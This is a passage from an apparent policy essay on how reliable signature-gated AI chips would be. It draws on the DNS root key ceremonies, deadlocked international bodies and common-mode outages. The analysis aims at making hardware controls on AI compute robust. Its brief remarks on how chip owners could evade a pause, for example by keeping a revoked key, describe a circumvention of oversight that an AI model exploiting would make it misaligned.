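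This case closely resembles Buterin's three bodies, because both use a 3-of-3 rule to stop a smaller group from acting alone. It also shows that expertise is not enough to prevent a lost key. Yung had to keep one key safe for one election, and few people understand the consequences of losing a key better than a cryptographer. An international body would presumably have more staff and stricter procedures than a volunteer committee, so the case is weak evidence of how often such a body would lose a key.

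The IACR could recover because it could rerun the election with new keys. If the keys had been wired into chips, it could not have replaced them. The association also had to give up some of its original protection, since any two trustees can now decrypt the votes together.

### How many signers can fail?

Under a k-of-n rule, an authorization needs signatures from k of the n signers, so a thief needs k keys to forge one. The chips stop once n−k+1 signers are absent, because fewer than k remain. The same number must refuse to sign to start a deliberate pause. For example, a 3-of-3 rule requires three stolen keys for a forgery but only one absence for a stop, while a 2-of-3 rule requires two of each.

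The two numbers always add up to n+1, so with a fixed number of signers, making forgery harder also makes an accidental stop easier. Protecting better against both requires more signers.

As a rough illustration, suppose signatures are due weekly and each of three signers is ready on 99% of signing dates, independently of the others. If all three must sign (3-of-3), the chance of missing a date is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which means about 1.5 missed signatures a year. If any two are enough (2-of-3), a signature is missed only when at least two signers fail on the same date. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which means about one missed signature in 64 years. Even if each signer were ready 99.9% of the time, a 3-of-3 regime would miss a date about once every six years.

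If a signer misses a date, the grace period may give them time to catch up before any chips stop, but a grace period doesn't help when a key is permanently lost. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being permanently lost each year, and nobody can replace it. Under 3-of-3, losing any one key stops the chips permanently, and the chance of that happening within five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Under 2-of-3, the chips stop permanently only if two keys are lost, which has a chance of about 0.7% over the same period.

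The table applies the same assumptions to two larger groups.

| Rule | Stolen keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to pause | Missed weekly signatures | Permanent stop within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 a year | 14% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 64 years | 0.7% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 20 years | 2.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in about 2,000 years | 0.1% |

The main drawback of a 2-of-3 rule is that no single signer can start a pause, however serious it thinks the danger is. A 4-of-5 rule also requires two refusals to start a pause, but it makes forgery much harder. A 3-of-5 rule almost eliminates accidental stops, but a majority of signers must agree to a deliberate one.

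If a 2-of-3 regime always replaced a lost key within a month, the chips would stop permanently only if a second key were lost during that month. This would reduce the five-year risk of a permanent stop from 0.7% to about 0.025%.

The 1% figures are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that signers fail independently. Signers that bought the same model of HSM, or hired the same backup firm, could lose their keys together. Signers could also all stop signing for the same political reason. The smallest numbers in the table are the least trustworthy, because a shared cause may be far more likely than several separate accidents.

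### The internet's root key

The closest working precedent is the key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that ends at one key pair, the root key signing key. Resolvers that check signatures store the public half of this pair. If they could not find a current signature from the key, they would treat answers as invalid, and their users would lose access to most websites. A missed renewal would have the same effect as a deliberate shutdown, as it would for chips that need regular signatures.

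IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, keeps the private key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. It normally holds a signing ceremony every three months to produce signatures for one quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each signature to 21 days, so each ceremony produces a series of signatures to be used one after another.

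Fourteen experts with no ties to the organisations that run the root serve as officers for the HSMs, seven for each site. Activating an HSM takes three of the seven officers for its site. Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box there, and the box contains the smartcard that the HSM needs. All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. The boxes, safes and guards provide the protection, and the shared PIN presumably means that nobody can halt a ceremony by forgetting a PIN.

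Backups of the key are encrypted, and a separate group of outsiders holds seven shares of the secret that unlocks them. Any five shares are enough. Every year, each holder has to prove that their share still exists, which would catch a loss like the IACR's before anyone needed the key. IANA's policy also requires a recovery procedure for the loss of two shares, since losing a third would make the backups unreadable.

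The DNS root has been signed since 2010 and its key has never been lost. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the key without exceptions. But sixteen years without a loss is weak evidence that the risk is very low. Even if the true risk were 17% a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no loss in that time. The arrangements for guarding the key are a better reason for confidence than the length of the record.

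IANA's three-of-seven rule controls access to a single key that belongs to one organisation, while Buterin's three bodies would each have their own key. Each body could copy IANA's arrangement internally, so that one person's mistake could not lose the body's key, a protection the IACR's trustees did not have.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The DNS root key's two serious scares both came in early 2020. A key ceremony was due in El Segundo on 12 February. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) describes how staff went to upgrade a lock the day before and found that the safe would not open. The lock registered the correct combination, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, partly because the drilling triggered its defences against burglars.

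The safe was open by 15 February, and Davies scheduled the ceremony for midnight that day (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). The delay was the first in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

Internet users did not notice the four-day delay, because the signatures were for the quarter beginning in April and the ceremony had been scheduled more than six weeks ahead of it. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) also notes that staff could have moved the ceremony to the complete replica facility in Virginia. If chips had depended on weekly signatures from a single site, with no grace period, the same delay would have stopped all of them.

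The pandemic threatened the next ceremony, on 23 April, because the officers could not travel. Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail in July, as Domain Incite (2020) reported. IANA considered several fallbacks, including drilling open the officers' deposit boxes. Instead, four officers sent their keys to staff in California in tamper-evident bags and watched over a video link. Seven people were in the room, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They made nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year. IANA had changed its key policy on 7 April to allow for this, and it withheld the extra signatures until they were due.

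In an emergency, IANA could have drilled the boxes and signed without the officers, because its three-of-seven rule depends on locks. The IACR had no such option, because its rule depended on mathematics. But anything that allows an emergency signature also gives insiders a way to sign without permission. When IANA published its options, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. This objection is even stronger for a pause, because if a signer's staff could bypass its officers to prevent an accidental stop, they could also do so to break a deliberate one.

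Davies has also raised the idea of a standby key, which resolvers would accept in advance and IANA would use only if the main key failed. The standby key would have to be stored elsewhere, so that one disaster could not destroy both, and the second site would need security as good as the first. Chip makers could likewise wire a standby public key into their chips. This is the only remedy for a lost key that works with mask ROM, but makers have to include it before selling the chips, and a thief who steals the standby key can use it immediately.

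### Changing the root key

IANA has replaced the root key only twice. Each resolver has its own copy of the public key, and no central authority can update them all. IANA introduces a new key by publishing it with a signature from the old one. A resolver adds the new key to its trusted list after seeing it for 30 days. This method requires the old private key, so it suits planned changes better than emergencies.

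IANA planned the first change of the DNS root key for October 2017. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and the reports suggested that many did not have the new one. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the data were noisy and sometimes contradictory, so the organisations involved postponed the change for a year to investigate. It went ahead in October 2018 with few problems, although ESNOG's *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS* mentions visible trouble at a medium-sized internet provider in Ireland.

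The plan had been to change the key every three years, but the next change took eight. The pandemic disrupted the schedule. IANA then generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it, because the manufacturer of its HSMs was ending support for them and the key would have outlasted the hardware. IANA bought different HSMs and generated another key in 2024. Signers whose keys are wired into chips could face the same problem but be unable to switch existing chips to a new key. If a chip maker sold one design for three years and each chip ran for five, the signers would need the same private key for eight years, even if their HSM supplier ended support.

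IANA published the 2024 key in the root in January 2025, 21 months before using it. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had accepted it. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, used online advertisements to test the resolvers behind ordinary users (*Rolling the root key*, 2026). In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have one that trusted the new key. A refined test found that 12% clearly did and 7% clearly did not, with the rest unclear or not reporting. APNIC considered the low figure improbable and blamed the method, but nobody could say beforehand how many people the change would cut off.

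The switch took place on 11 October 2026, and no major disruption followed. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints in online forums. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains and emails were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router said its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever signature checking was on. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that four days after the switch ICANN, IANA's parent organisation, declared the change complete and said it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. Neither account gives the number of systems that failed.

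This is encouraging for regimes that keep public keys in firmware, but the root had advantages that those regimes might lack. IANA had nearly two years to prepare and still had the old key. Resolvers are also usually online, whereas some AI chips sit in storage or behind air gaps. If 5% of ten million chips missed a key change, 500,000 would stop until they were updated. Signers could at least measure readiness better than IANA could. In Petrie's firmware design, chips would sign reports of their own firmware version, which regulators could demand before switching keys.

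The evidence is less reassuring for stolen keys, because devices can keep a key after it is revoked. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the original root key on their lists of trusted keys in July 2026, although IANA had revoked it in 2019. Most of the resolvers' operators probably never noticed, and the leftover key does no harm as long as nobody has a copy of its private half. But AI chip owners who wanted to escape a pause would have a reason to keep an old key on purpose.

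Even a routine key change by the signers can go wrong. In May 2026, many German websites became unreachable for people whose DNS resolvers check signatures, and the registry for .de addresses linked the outage to a scheduled key change. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (2026), stored copies of earlier answers reduced the effect for the first two or three hours. Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, then ended the problem for its own users by setting its resolver to stop checking signatures for .de. Owners of signature-gated chips would not be able to turn off the check.

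## What happens if a signing body is deadlocked, sanctioned or dissolved?

A body can hold its key securely and still fail to sign, because somebody needs the authority to use it. In an international organisation, that authority usually comes from a meeting of governments. Buterin calls for three major international bodies to sign, but doesn't name them or say how each would decide. Later in the same essay he warns that the world is becoming less cooperative, which is a problem for a scheme that needs three such bodies to act every week.

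A body with an intact key can fail to sign for several reasons:

- Too few members attend for a quorum, or the post of the official who must approve the signature is vacant.
- One member vetoes the renewal.
- Members stop paying, and the staff who run the equipment leave.
- A court in the host country forbids the staff to sign.
- Sanctions make it illegal for the body's bank or software supplier to deal with it.
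- The member states dissolve the body.

Even a dispute that sounds petty can deadlock a body for years. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) describes how the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 because Libya refused to take its turn as president. Its members did not meet in full again until 2012.

### When is a refusal a pause?

A refusal to sign counts as a pause only if the body has decided, under its own rules, that AI development should stop for a while. Otherwise the stop is an accident, for example, when one member blocks the signature to win a concession on an unrelated issue.

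Real disputes are often harder to classify. A government might say it is blocking a signature because AI has become dangerous, and in the same week ask for relief from sanctions. It might sincerely want both. Requiring a recorded vote with published reasons would help outsiders judge its motives, but a government can publish reasons that aren't its real ones.

A government may gain more from threatening to withhold a signature than from withholding it. Under a broadcast scheme, a stop does the most harm to the countries with the most AI chips. A government with few chips would lose little by blocking a renewal and could demand large concessions for letting it through. Its main reason for restraint would be fear of retaliation.

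Each renewal vote is also a new chance to bargain. If a body's governing council had to approve every weekly signature, there would be 52 such chances a year. If the council instead approved a year of signatures at once and left the staff to issue them weekly, there would be only one, although with more at stake.

### A permission that lapsed: aid to Syria

The closest precedent is the UN Security Council's permission to carry aid into north-west Syria. From July 2014 the UN could deliver aid to areas outside the Syrian government's control without its consent, but only while the Council kept renewing that permission. Each renewal needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

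Russia, Syria's ally, used the deadlines to shrink the scheme. Lederer of the Associated Press reported that Russia, with China's backing, got the number of authorised crossings cut from four to one and each mandate cut from a year to six months, which doubled the number of deadlines. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) counts five Russian vetoes on the subject between 2019 and July 2023. The earlier vetoes had become a step in the negotiation, after which both sides wrote new drafts and eventually agreed on one.

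In 2023 the UN Security Council did not renew its mandate for cross-border aid to Syria before it expired on 10 July. Brazil and Switzerland, which were drafting the renewal, circulated a first text on 29 June that would have kept the last crossing under the mandate, Bab al-Hawa, open for 12 months. Russia wanted six months, and the drafters came down to nine. The Council voted on 11 July. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*, 13 members voted for the nine-month text, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's six-month text then got only two votes, from Russia and China.

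Across the two votes, all fifteen members voted to keep the crossing open for at least six months, but they disagreed about duration and conditions, and the permission lapsed.

Security Council Report (2023) cites a UN figure that about 85% of the aid trucked into the region from Türkiye had come through Bab al-Hawa. Two smaller crossings stayed open because Syria had authorised them after the February earthquake. On 13 July Syria offered its own six-month permission for Bab al-Hawa, on condition that the UN did not communicate with groups designated as terrorist. It also wanted the Red Cross and the Syrian Red Crescent to supervise distribution, although neither was present in the area. According to ReliefWeb, UN convoys through Bab al-Hawa resumed on 19 September, which was 71 days after the lapse.

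Even a short lapse can interrupt deliveries for much longer. In 2022 the UN mandate for aid deliveries into Syria expired on 10 July and the Security Council renewed it on 12 July, but the first UN convoy did not cross until 28 July, according to Al-Monitor (2022). The crossing's media director said the interruption lasted more than 20 days, according to The New Arab's *First humanitarian aid convoy enters Syria's Idlib after UN crossing vote* (2022).

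The Council did not revive the 2023 mandate. The Assad government fell in December 2024. By October 2026, Syria's ambassador to the UN was discussing a move from emergency relief to recovery (Ibrahim, 2026, *Olabi, UN official discuss Syria's transition from humanitarian response to recovery*). The dispute ended because the government in Damascus changed, and the owners of halted chips could not rely on a similar political change to get their chips running again.

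### Seven years without a quorum at the WTO

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes. It has seven seats, and three members sit on each case. Filling a seat takes a consensus of the WTO's more than 160 members, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States blocked appointments as the body's members finished their terms. *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's economy ministry (METI), dates the departures from June 2017. On 11 December 2019 the number of members fell below three, so the body could no longer decide new appeals, and a year later it had no members.

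The WTO's Appellate Body still has no members. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Talks on wider reform continue, but in late October Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) rated the prospects of agreement as poor so far. A signer paralysed for as long as the Appellate Body, about seven years, would have missed about 364 weekly signatures. A grace period long enough to cover that gap would be too long to allow a real pause.

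The United States says that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating new rights and obligations, and has listed 56 examples. This complaint is about how the body did its work, so it doesn't fit either category above very well. A government could likewise block appointments to a signing body because it wanted to reform it, without having a view on whether AI development should pause.

WTO members had two and a half years' notice between the first departures from the Appellate Body and the loss of its quorum, and they didn't find a solution. Some later set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which participating governments take their appeals to arbitrators. It works because any two willing governments can settle a dispute between themselves. Chip owners could not agree on their own replacement for a broadcast signature, because their chips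 would reject any substitute that the manufacturer had not provided for.

Trade also continued without the Appellate Body, because goods do not need its approval to cross a border. The institutions that look most resilient in a crisis may be ones whose failure to act has never stopped anything.

### Sanctions and departing members

In February 2025 the US president ordered sanctions over the work of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. US companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned person. In May 2025 the press reported that the chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court. That autumn the court decided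 to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

The sanctions did not shut the court, which took Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, into custody in March 2025, a month after the order. A signer in the same position could probably keep signing for some time if it had spare equipment and staff who did not need an American bank. It would have more difficulty once an HSM failed and the manufacturer could not legally replace it.

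Sanctions could also make a valid signature unusable. Orders of this kind usually forbid Americans to receive services from a listed person, as well as to provide services to one. If the United States listed the signing body, an American data centre that loaded its weekly signature might be breaking the law. American chips would then stop while chips elsewhere kept running on the same signature.

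A signing body would lose members and money more slowly. The United States, which had been the World Health Organization's largest funder, left in January 2026, a year after giving notice. In May 2025 the other members had already approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, 21% below the original plan. Even after such a severe cut, signing once a week would take a tiny share of the budget.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves, but that the exit of a region's dominant power is associated with survival. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. These are correlations, and dominant powers may be more willing to leave organisations that can survive without them.

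### How often do international organisations die?

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. The count covers only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It excludes bodies created by other organisations, such as UNICEF. An organisation counted as dead if its members dissolved it, let its treaty expire, merged it or replaced it, or if it did nothing for ten years.

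The organizations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them, or about 8% of all 561, died within ten years of their founding. If three new signing bodies each had an independent 8% chance of dying in their first decade, there would be about a 22% chance of losing at least one, which would be enough to stop the chips under 3-of-3.

This estimate is probably too high for large global bodies. European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and technical and scientific organisations survived better than most. But the risk is much higher in bad periods. About 29% of existing organisations died in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. A crisis over advanced AI could be such a shock.

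Nearly half of the deaths (101 of 218) were mergers or replacements, in which another organisation took over at least some of the work. That may hardly count as a failure for a trade secretariat, but whether it does for a signing body depends on whether the successor gets the key before the next signature is due and whether the other governments accept it as the rightful successor.

Organisations can also lapse into inactivity without dying. Gray studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, year by year, and sorted them into three groups:

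| State | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Meets, and its members trade at least as much as their size, distance and similar factors predict | About 52% |
| Zombie | Still has some activity, but its members trade less than predicted | About 38% |
| Dead | Missing from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* or marked inactive there | About 10% |

Gray's zombies had offices and some level of activity, and a body in that condition could still produce a signature every week, so the 38% isn't the chance that a signer fails. But a zombie signer might no longer be able to notice a danger and decide to stop signing. In that case, it would keep the chips running reliably but be useless for pausing them, and nobody would find out until they needed a pause.

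Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that a stagnant organisation can still be useful, because by continuing to meet it can preserve its legal authority and revive when politics change. Her 2018 study links vitality to competent staff with the freedom to act. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts partly because its headquarters were in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when CARICOM was founded but later became poor and violent. The founders of a signing body would need to choose a city where good engineers will still want to live in twenty years.

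### Three bodies with the same members

A 3-of-3 regime is never more reliable than its least reliable signer. If two bodies sign on 99.9% of dates and the third signs on 95%, all three signatures arrive on about 94.8% of dates. If the first two never missed a date, that figure would rise only to 95%.

If one of the three signing bodies used the Security Council's rules, any one of five governments could stop the world's chips with a veto. If another had the WTO's membership and filled its essential posts by consensus, as the WTO does, any one of more than 160 governments could stop them just by blocking an appointment.

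The three bodies would probably share many members. Al Ramiah and colleagues take inspiration from the regimes built around the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States, China and Russia belong to both organisations and to the UN. The United States is due to pay between a fifth and a quarter of the regular budget of each, so a single decision by the US government could leave all three organisations short of money at once.

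A 3-of-3 regime is safer if its signing bodies fail from shared causes than if they fail independently. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of paralysis in a given decade. The chance that at least one fails is 27% if the causes are unrelated, but 10% if the same quarrel always paralyses all three together. In a 2-of-3 regime, shared causes instead raise the risk from 2.8% to 10%, because a spare signer helps only to the extent that it can keep working when the others can't.

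Designers could pick bodies with different members, funders and host countries, such as a treaty organisation, a scientific union and a regional body. But great powers would be reluctant to let organisations in which they have no seat switch off their AI chips, so the more independent the signers are, the harder it may be to get the regime adopted.

### Protecting the money, the suppliers and the staff

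Lost funding is the easiest problem to solve, because signing is cheap. If the signing operation cost $10 million a year, an endowment of about $330 million earning 3% above inflation could pay for it indefinitely. But governments can freeze money held in their banks, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. An endowment also prevents members from disciplining a misbehaving signer by withholding funds, which is one of the few ways they have to do so.

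Member states could promise by treaty never to sanction a signer or its suppliers. The treaty would not bind other countries, as in the ICC case, where the United States was not a party to the court's treaty. A government can also leave a treaty, and cautious suppliers may cut off a customer even when the law exempts it. Keeping spare equipment from manufacturers in several countries would be more dependable, though each additional manufacturer could tamper with the equipment.

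Another option is to give the key to technical custodians, who would sign under standing instructions that the political body could change. IANA's staff do something similar for the DNS root, and technical organisations tend to survive. But a court where the custodians live can order them to sign or to stop.

The custodians may also resist a pause. In early 2022, after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had to stay neutral. Custodians with that outlook would protect well against accidental stops, but if an order to stop signing came from a disputed vote, they might decide that neutrality meant continuing to sign.

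### Naming a successor in advance

The founding treaty could name a successor, and manufacturers could put its public key in every chip from the start. This works fairly well for dissolution, which is usually a public event with a date. The treaty could require the successor's private key to stay sealed until the signing body dissolves.

Handing over to a successor body works badly for deadlock, because someone has to declare that the first body has failed, and a deadlocked body can't do this itself. If the successor can decide for itself, it can also override a deliberate refusal to sign, so the first body loses its power to start a pause. An automatic trigger, such as three missed signatures, has the same flaw, because a body that was pausing on purpose would also miss three signatures.

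If no successor is named in advance, one may still emerge and set its own terms. Syria's government offered its permission three days after the Council's ran out, and the UN had little choice but to negotiate over the conditions. If a signer collapsed and the chips stopped working, whoever could produce an acceptable signature, perhaps a chip maker that controls the firmware, would have the same bargaining power.

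### Signing unless told to stop

The strongest remedy is to reverse the default, so that staff would have to sign every week unless a formal vote suspended that duty. The chips would then keep running during a deadlock.

The WTO already uses both kinds of default. South Centre's *Crisis at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) explains that the WTO's dispute system became almost automatic in the 1990s through "reverse consensus", under which a step goes ahead unless every member agrees to block it. At the meeting on 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel to examine US tariffs, but under the rules this could delay the panel only until Brazil asked again at a later meeting. At the November meeting, the United States also blocked Appellate Body appointments, which need ordinary consensus, for the 102nd time.

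At the World Trade Organization, rulings can be adopted without consensus, but appointing Appellate Body members requires it, and blocked appointments have disabled much of the ruling process. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the ruling then never becomes binding. By early 2022, 21 disputes were stuck in this way. A duty to sign would need the same protection from deadlock at every step that signing depends on, including appointments. If the staff must sign by default but can only be appointed by consensus, a single government can still stop the chips by blocking appointments until the existing staff retire.

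The main objection to reversing the default is that it makes a real pause harder to start. Under the Syrian mandate's rules, one veto ended the permission to deliver aid. If the default had been reversed, aid would have continued until the Council voted to end it, and Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Most people would prefer that outcome for aid, but the same rule would let a government determined to keep racing on AI veto the pause.

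The number of votes needed to suspend signing is therefore the important choice:

| The body's rule | If members deadlock | What a deliberate pause takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign only after a vote to renew | Chips stop | Enough members to block renewal |
| Sign unless a majority suspends, with vetoes | Chips run | A majority and no veto |
| Sign unless a third of members suspend | Chips run | A third of members |

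A 3-of-3 rule weakens the objection somewhat, since only one of the three bodies would have to pass a suspension. But if the same governments hold vetoes in all three, any one of them could block a suspension in every body. Letting a third of the members suspend signing, with no vetoes, seems the best compromise of the three options. It prevents a single government from stopping the chips to extract concessions, though a determined bloc still could.

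The Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal went further. It let any participating state file a complaint, after which UN sanctions on Iran would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia, China and Iran rejected the move as invalid. In a similar dispute over a suspension, a signer's staff would have until the next signature was due to choose between two groups of governments, each claiming that the law was on its side.

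*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a formal model with a milder version of the reversed default, in which an AI agent that is already running needs less net support to continue than a stopped agent needs to start. The paper proposes that the people affected by an agent should regularly decide whether it gets another signed compute licence. Supporters and objectors both contribute a special currency, and a formula favours many small contributors over a few rich ones. In the paper's example, five supporters who give 4 units each score 100 together, and one objector who gives 36 units scores 36, which leaves net support of 64.

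Suppose an agent needs a score of 70 to start and 50 to keep running. A running agent with a score of 64 continues, so a modest loss of support does not stop it. But the model also requires a minimum level of support in every period. If too few supporters turned up in one period, the agent would halt, and a score of 64 in the next period would not restart it. A signing body that copied this rule would need an exception for stops that nobody had voted for. Chandra and colleagues also restrict their model to agents whose harm is reversible, which excludes the catastrophes that a worldwide pause is meant to prevent.

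If calling a meeting to vote takes two weeks, a reversed default also adds two weeks to the pause delay. To avoid this, the signing body could let a small group of officials suspend signing immediately for perhaps 14 days. Staff would then have to resume signing unless the full membership had voted to extend the pause. A mistaken or coerced suspension would end by itself, but so would a justified one if the governments could not agree in time.

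## Could a bug disable every chip at once?

A bug could disable every chip at once if every chip shares the part that contains it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail together because they have the same flaw. Adding more components with that flaw gives no protection.

A Google data centre in London had such a failure on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud reports that an underground cable fault cut the mains supply. Batteries could carry the load for about five minutes, during which the diesel generators should have started. Two controllers could give the start command. The standby could replace the active one if it broke, but both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so the standby gave no protection against an error they shared. The sensors still detected voltage on a second supply line that staff had disconnected for repairs, so neither controller started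 the generators. The same false reading blocked staff when they tried to switch the load to another supply remotely. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

Spare AI chips also can't protect against a bug that every chip shares. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 chips fail every day, and a modest stock of spares covers them. Now suppose the chips share a bug that has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping them all on any given day. The average is still 100 chips a day, but nothing happens on most days, and about once every three years all 100,000 chips stop, along with the spares.

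### Where a fault could sit

An authorization starts in the signers' software and ends in the chip's circuits, and a bug anywhere along the way can stop chips worldwide.

| Location | Example | State of the chips | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing software | The program writes the wrong date or garbles the signature | Locked | Signers fix the program and sign again |
| Message format | A new message has a field that chips can't read | Locked, or worse if the message crashes the chip's checking software | Signers send a message in the old format |
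| Distribution | Servers send every site a damaged copy | Locked | Owners fetch a good copy elsewhere |
| Firmware | The checking code mishandles a date or a counter | Locked if the chip can still load new firmware, otherwise bricked | The chip maker issues an update and each owner installs it |
| Silicon | A circuit rejects valid signatures | Bricked, unless signers can find signatures that it accepts | Owners replace the chips |

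Faults outside the chip are usually the easiest to repair, because the signer can send out a corrected signature as quickly as it sent the bad one. The .de outage of May 2026, which the German registry linked to a key change, appears to have started with the signer.

Three signing bodies that use the same program have the same weakness as Google's two controllers. Giving each body a different program would make a stop less likely if the chips needed signatures from any two of the three bodies, but more likely if they needed all three, because any one failure would then stop the chips.

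The order of a chip's startup steps is critical to recovering from firmware faults. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip loads its firmware before it checks for a licence, so a locked chip can still receive a repair. If a chip needed a licence before it would accept new firmware, an ordinary software error could permanently disable it.

### One file and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the innermost part of Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers' computers a small file of new detection rules, and the computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read it. The new file contained the first rule that needed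 a specific value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20.

CrowdStrike checked such files with a program before release, but that program was also written for 21 inputs. The company's tests missed the error because they also accepted any value in the last field.

The file contained only data, not program code. A weekly authorization is also a small data file that every chip has to read. The faulty software had been in use since February and had handled several earlier files of the same type without trouble. Signature-gated chips could likewise accept signatures for months and then fail on the first one that used a new field.

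Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a replacement. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start a machine in safe mode and delete the file. Getting about 99% of the affected software back online took until 29 July, ten days after the crash.

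The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion, or $43.6 million each on average, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Fortune (2024) cites forecasts that insurance would cover only $300 million to $1.5 billion of the losses. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at $500 million, though CrowdStrike disputed the blame, as Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports. These early estimates are rough, but they show that a fault in under 1% of machines can cost billions of dollars when those machines run airlines, hospitals and banks.

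A chip would be much safer if it rejected a bad message and kept running on its current authorization. The signers would then have the rest of the grace period to send a corrected message. The blocks in Petrie's 2025 design should behave this way, because each adds to its allowance only after checking the signature.

However, the blocks depend on a controller to collect their nonces and hand out the licences. Petrie suggests using a small processor already on the chip, and says that its security requirements are less demanding because the blocks trust nothing outside themselves. But the controller must be as reliable as the blocks. If a malformed file crashed it on every chip, no block would receive a licence, and all of them would eventually lock.

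### An authorization check that failed worldwide

Google Cloud's June 2025 failure is an even closer parallel, because the faulty part was an authorization check. Before Google's servers act on a customer's request, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its usage limits. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose online checkouts failed that day, reproduces Google's incident report.

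On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control and released it one region at a time. The new code never ran during this rollout, because it needed a type of policy entry that nobody had yet created. On 12 June somebody added an entry with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the new code crashed in every region because it had no instructions for handling blanks.

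Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built a "red button" that could turn off the new code, and it had taken effect everywhere within 40 minutes. The largest regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database. Google could not post a notice for the first hour because the outage had also taken down its status page. The affected companies included OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

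### Two expiry dates that nobody was watching

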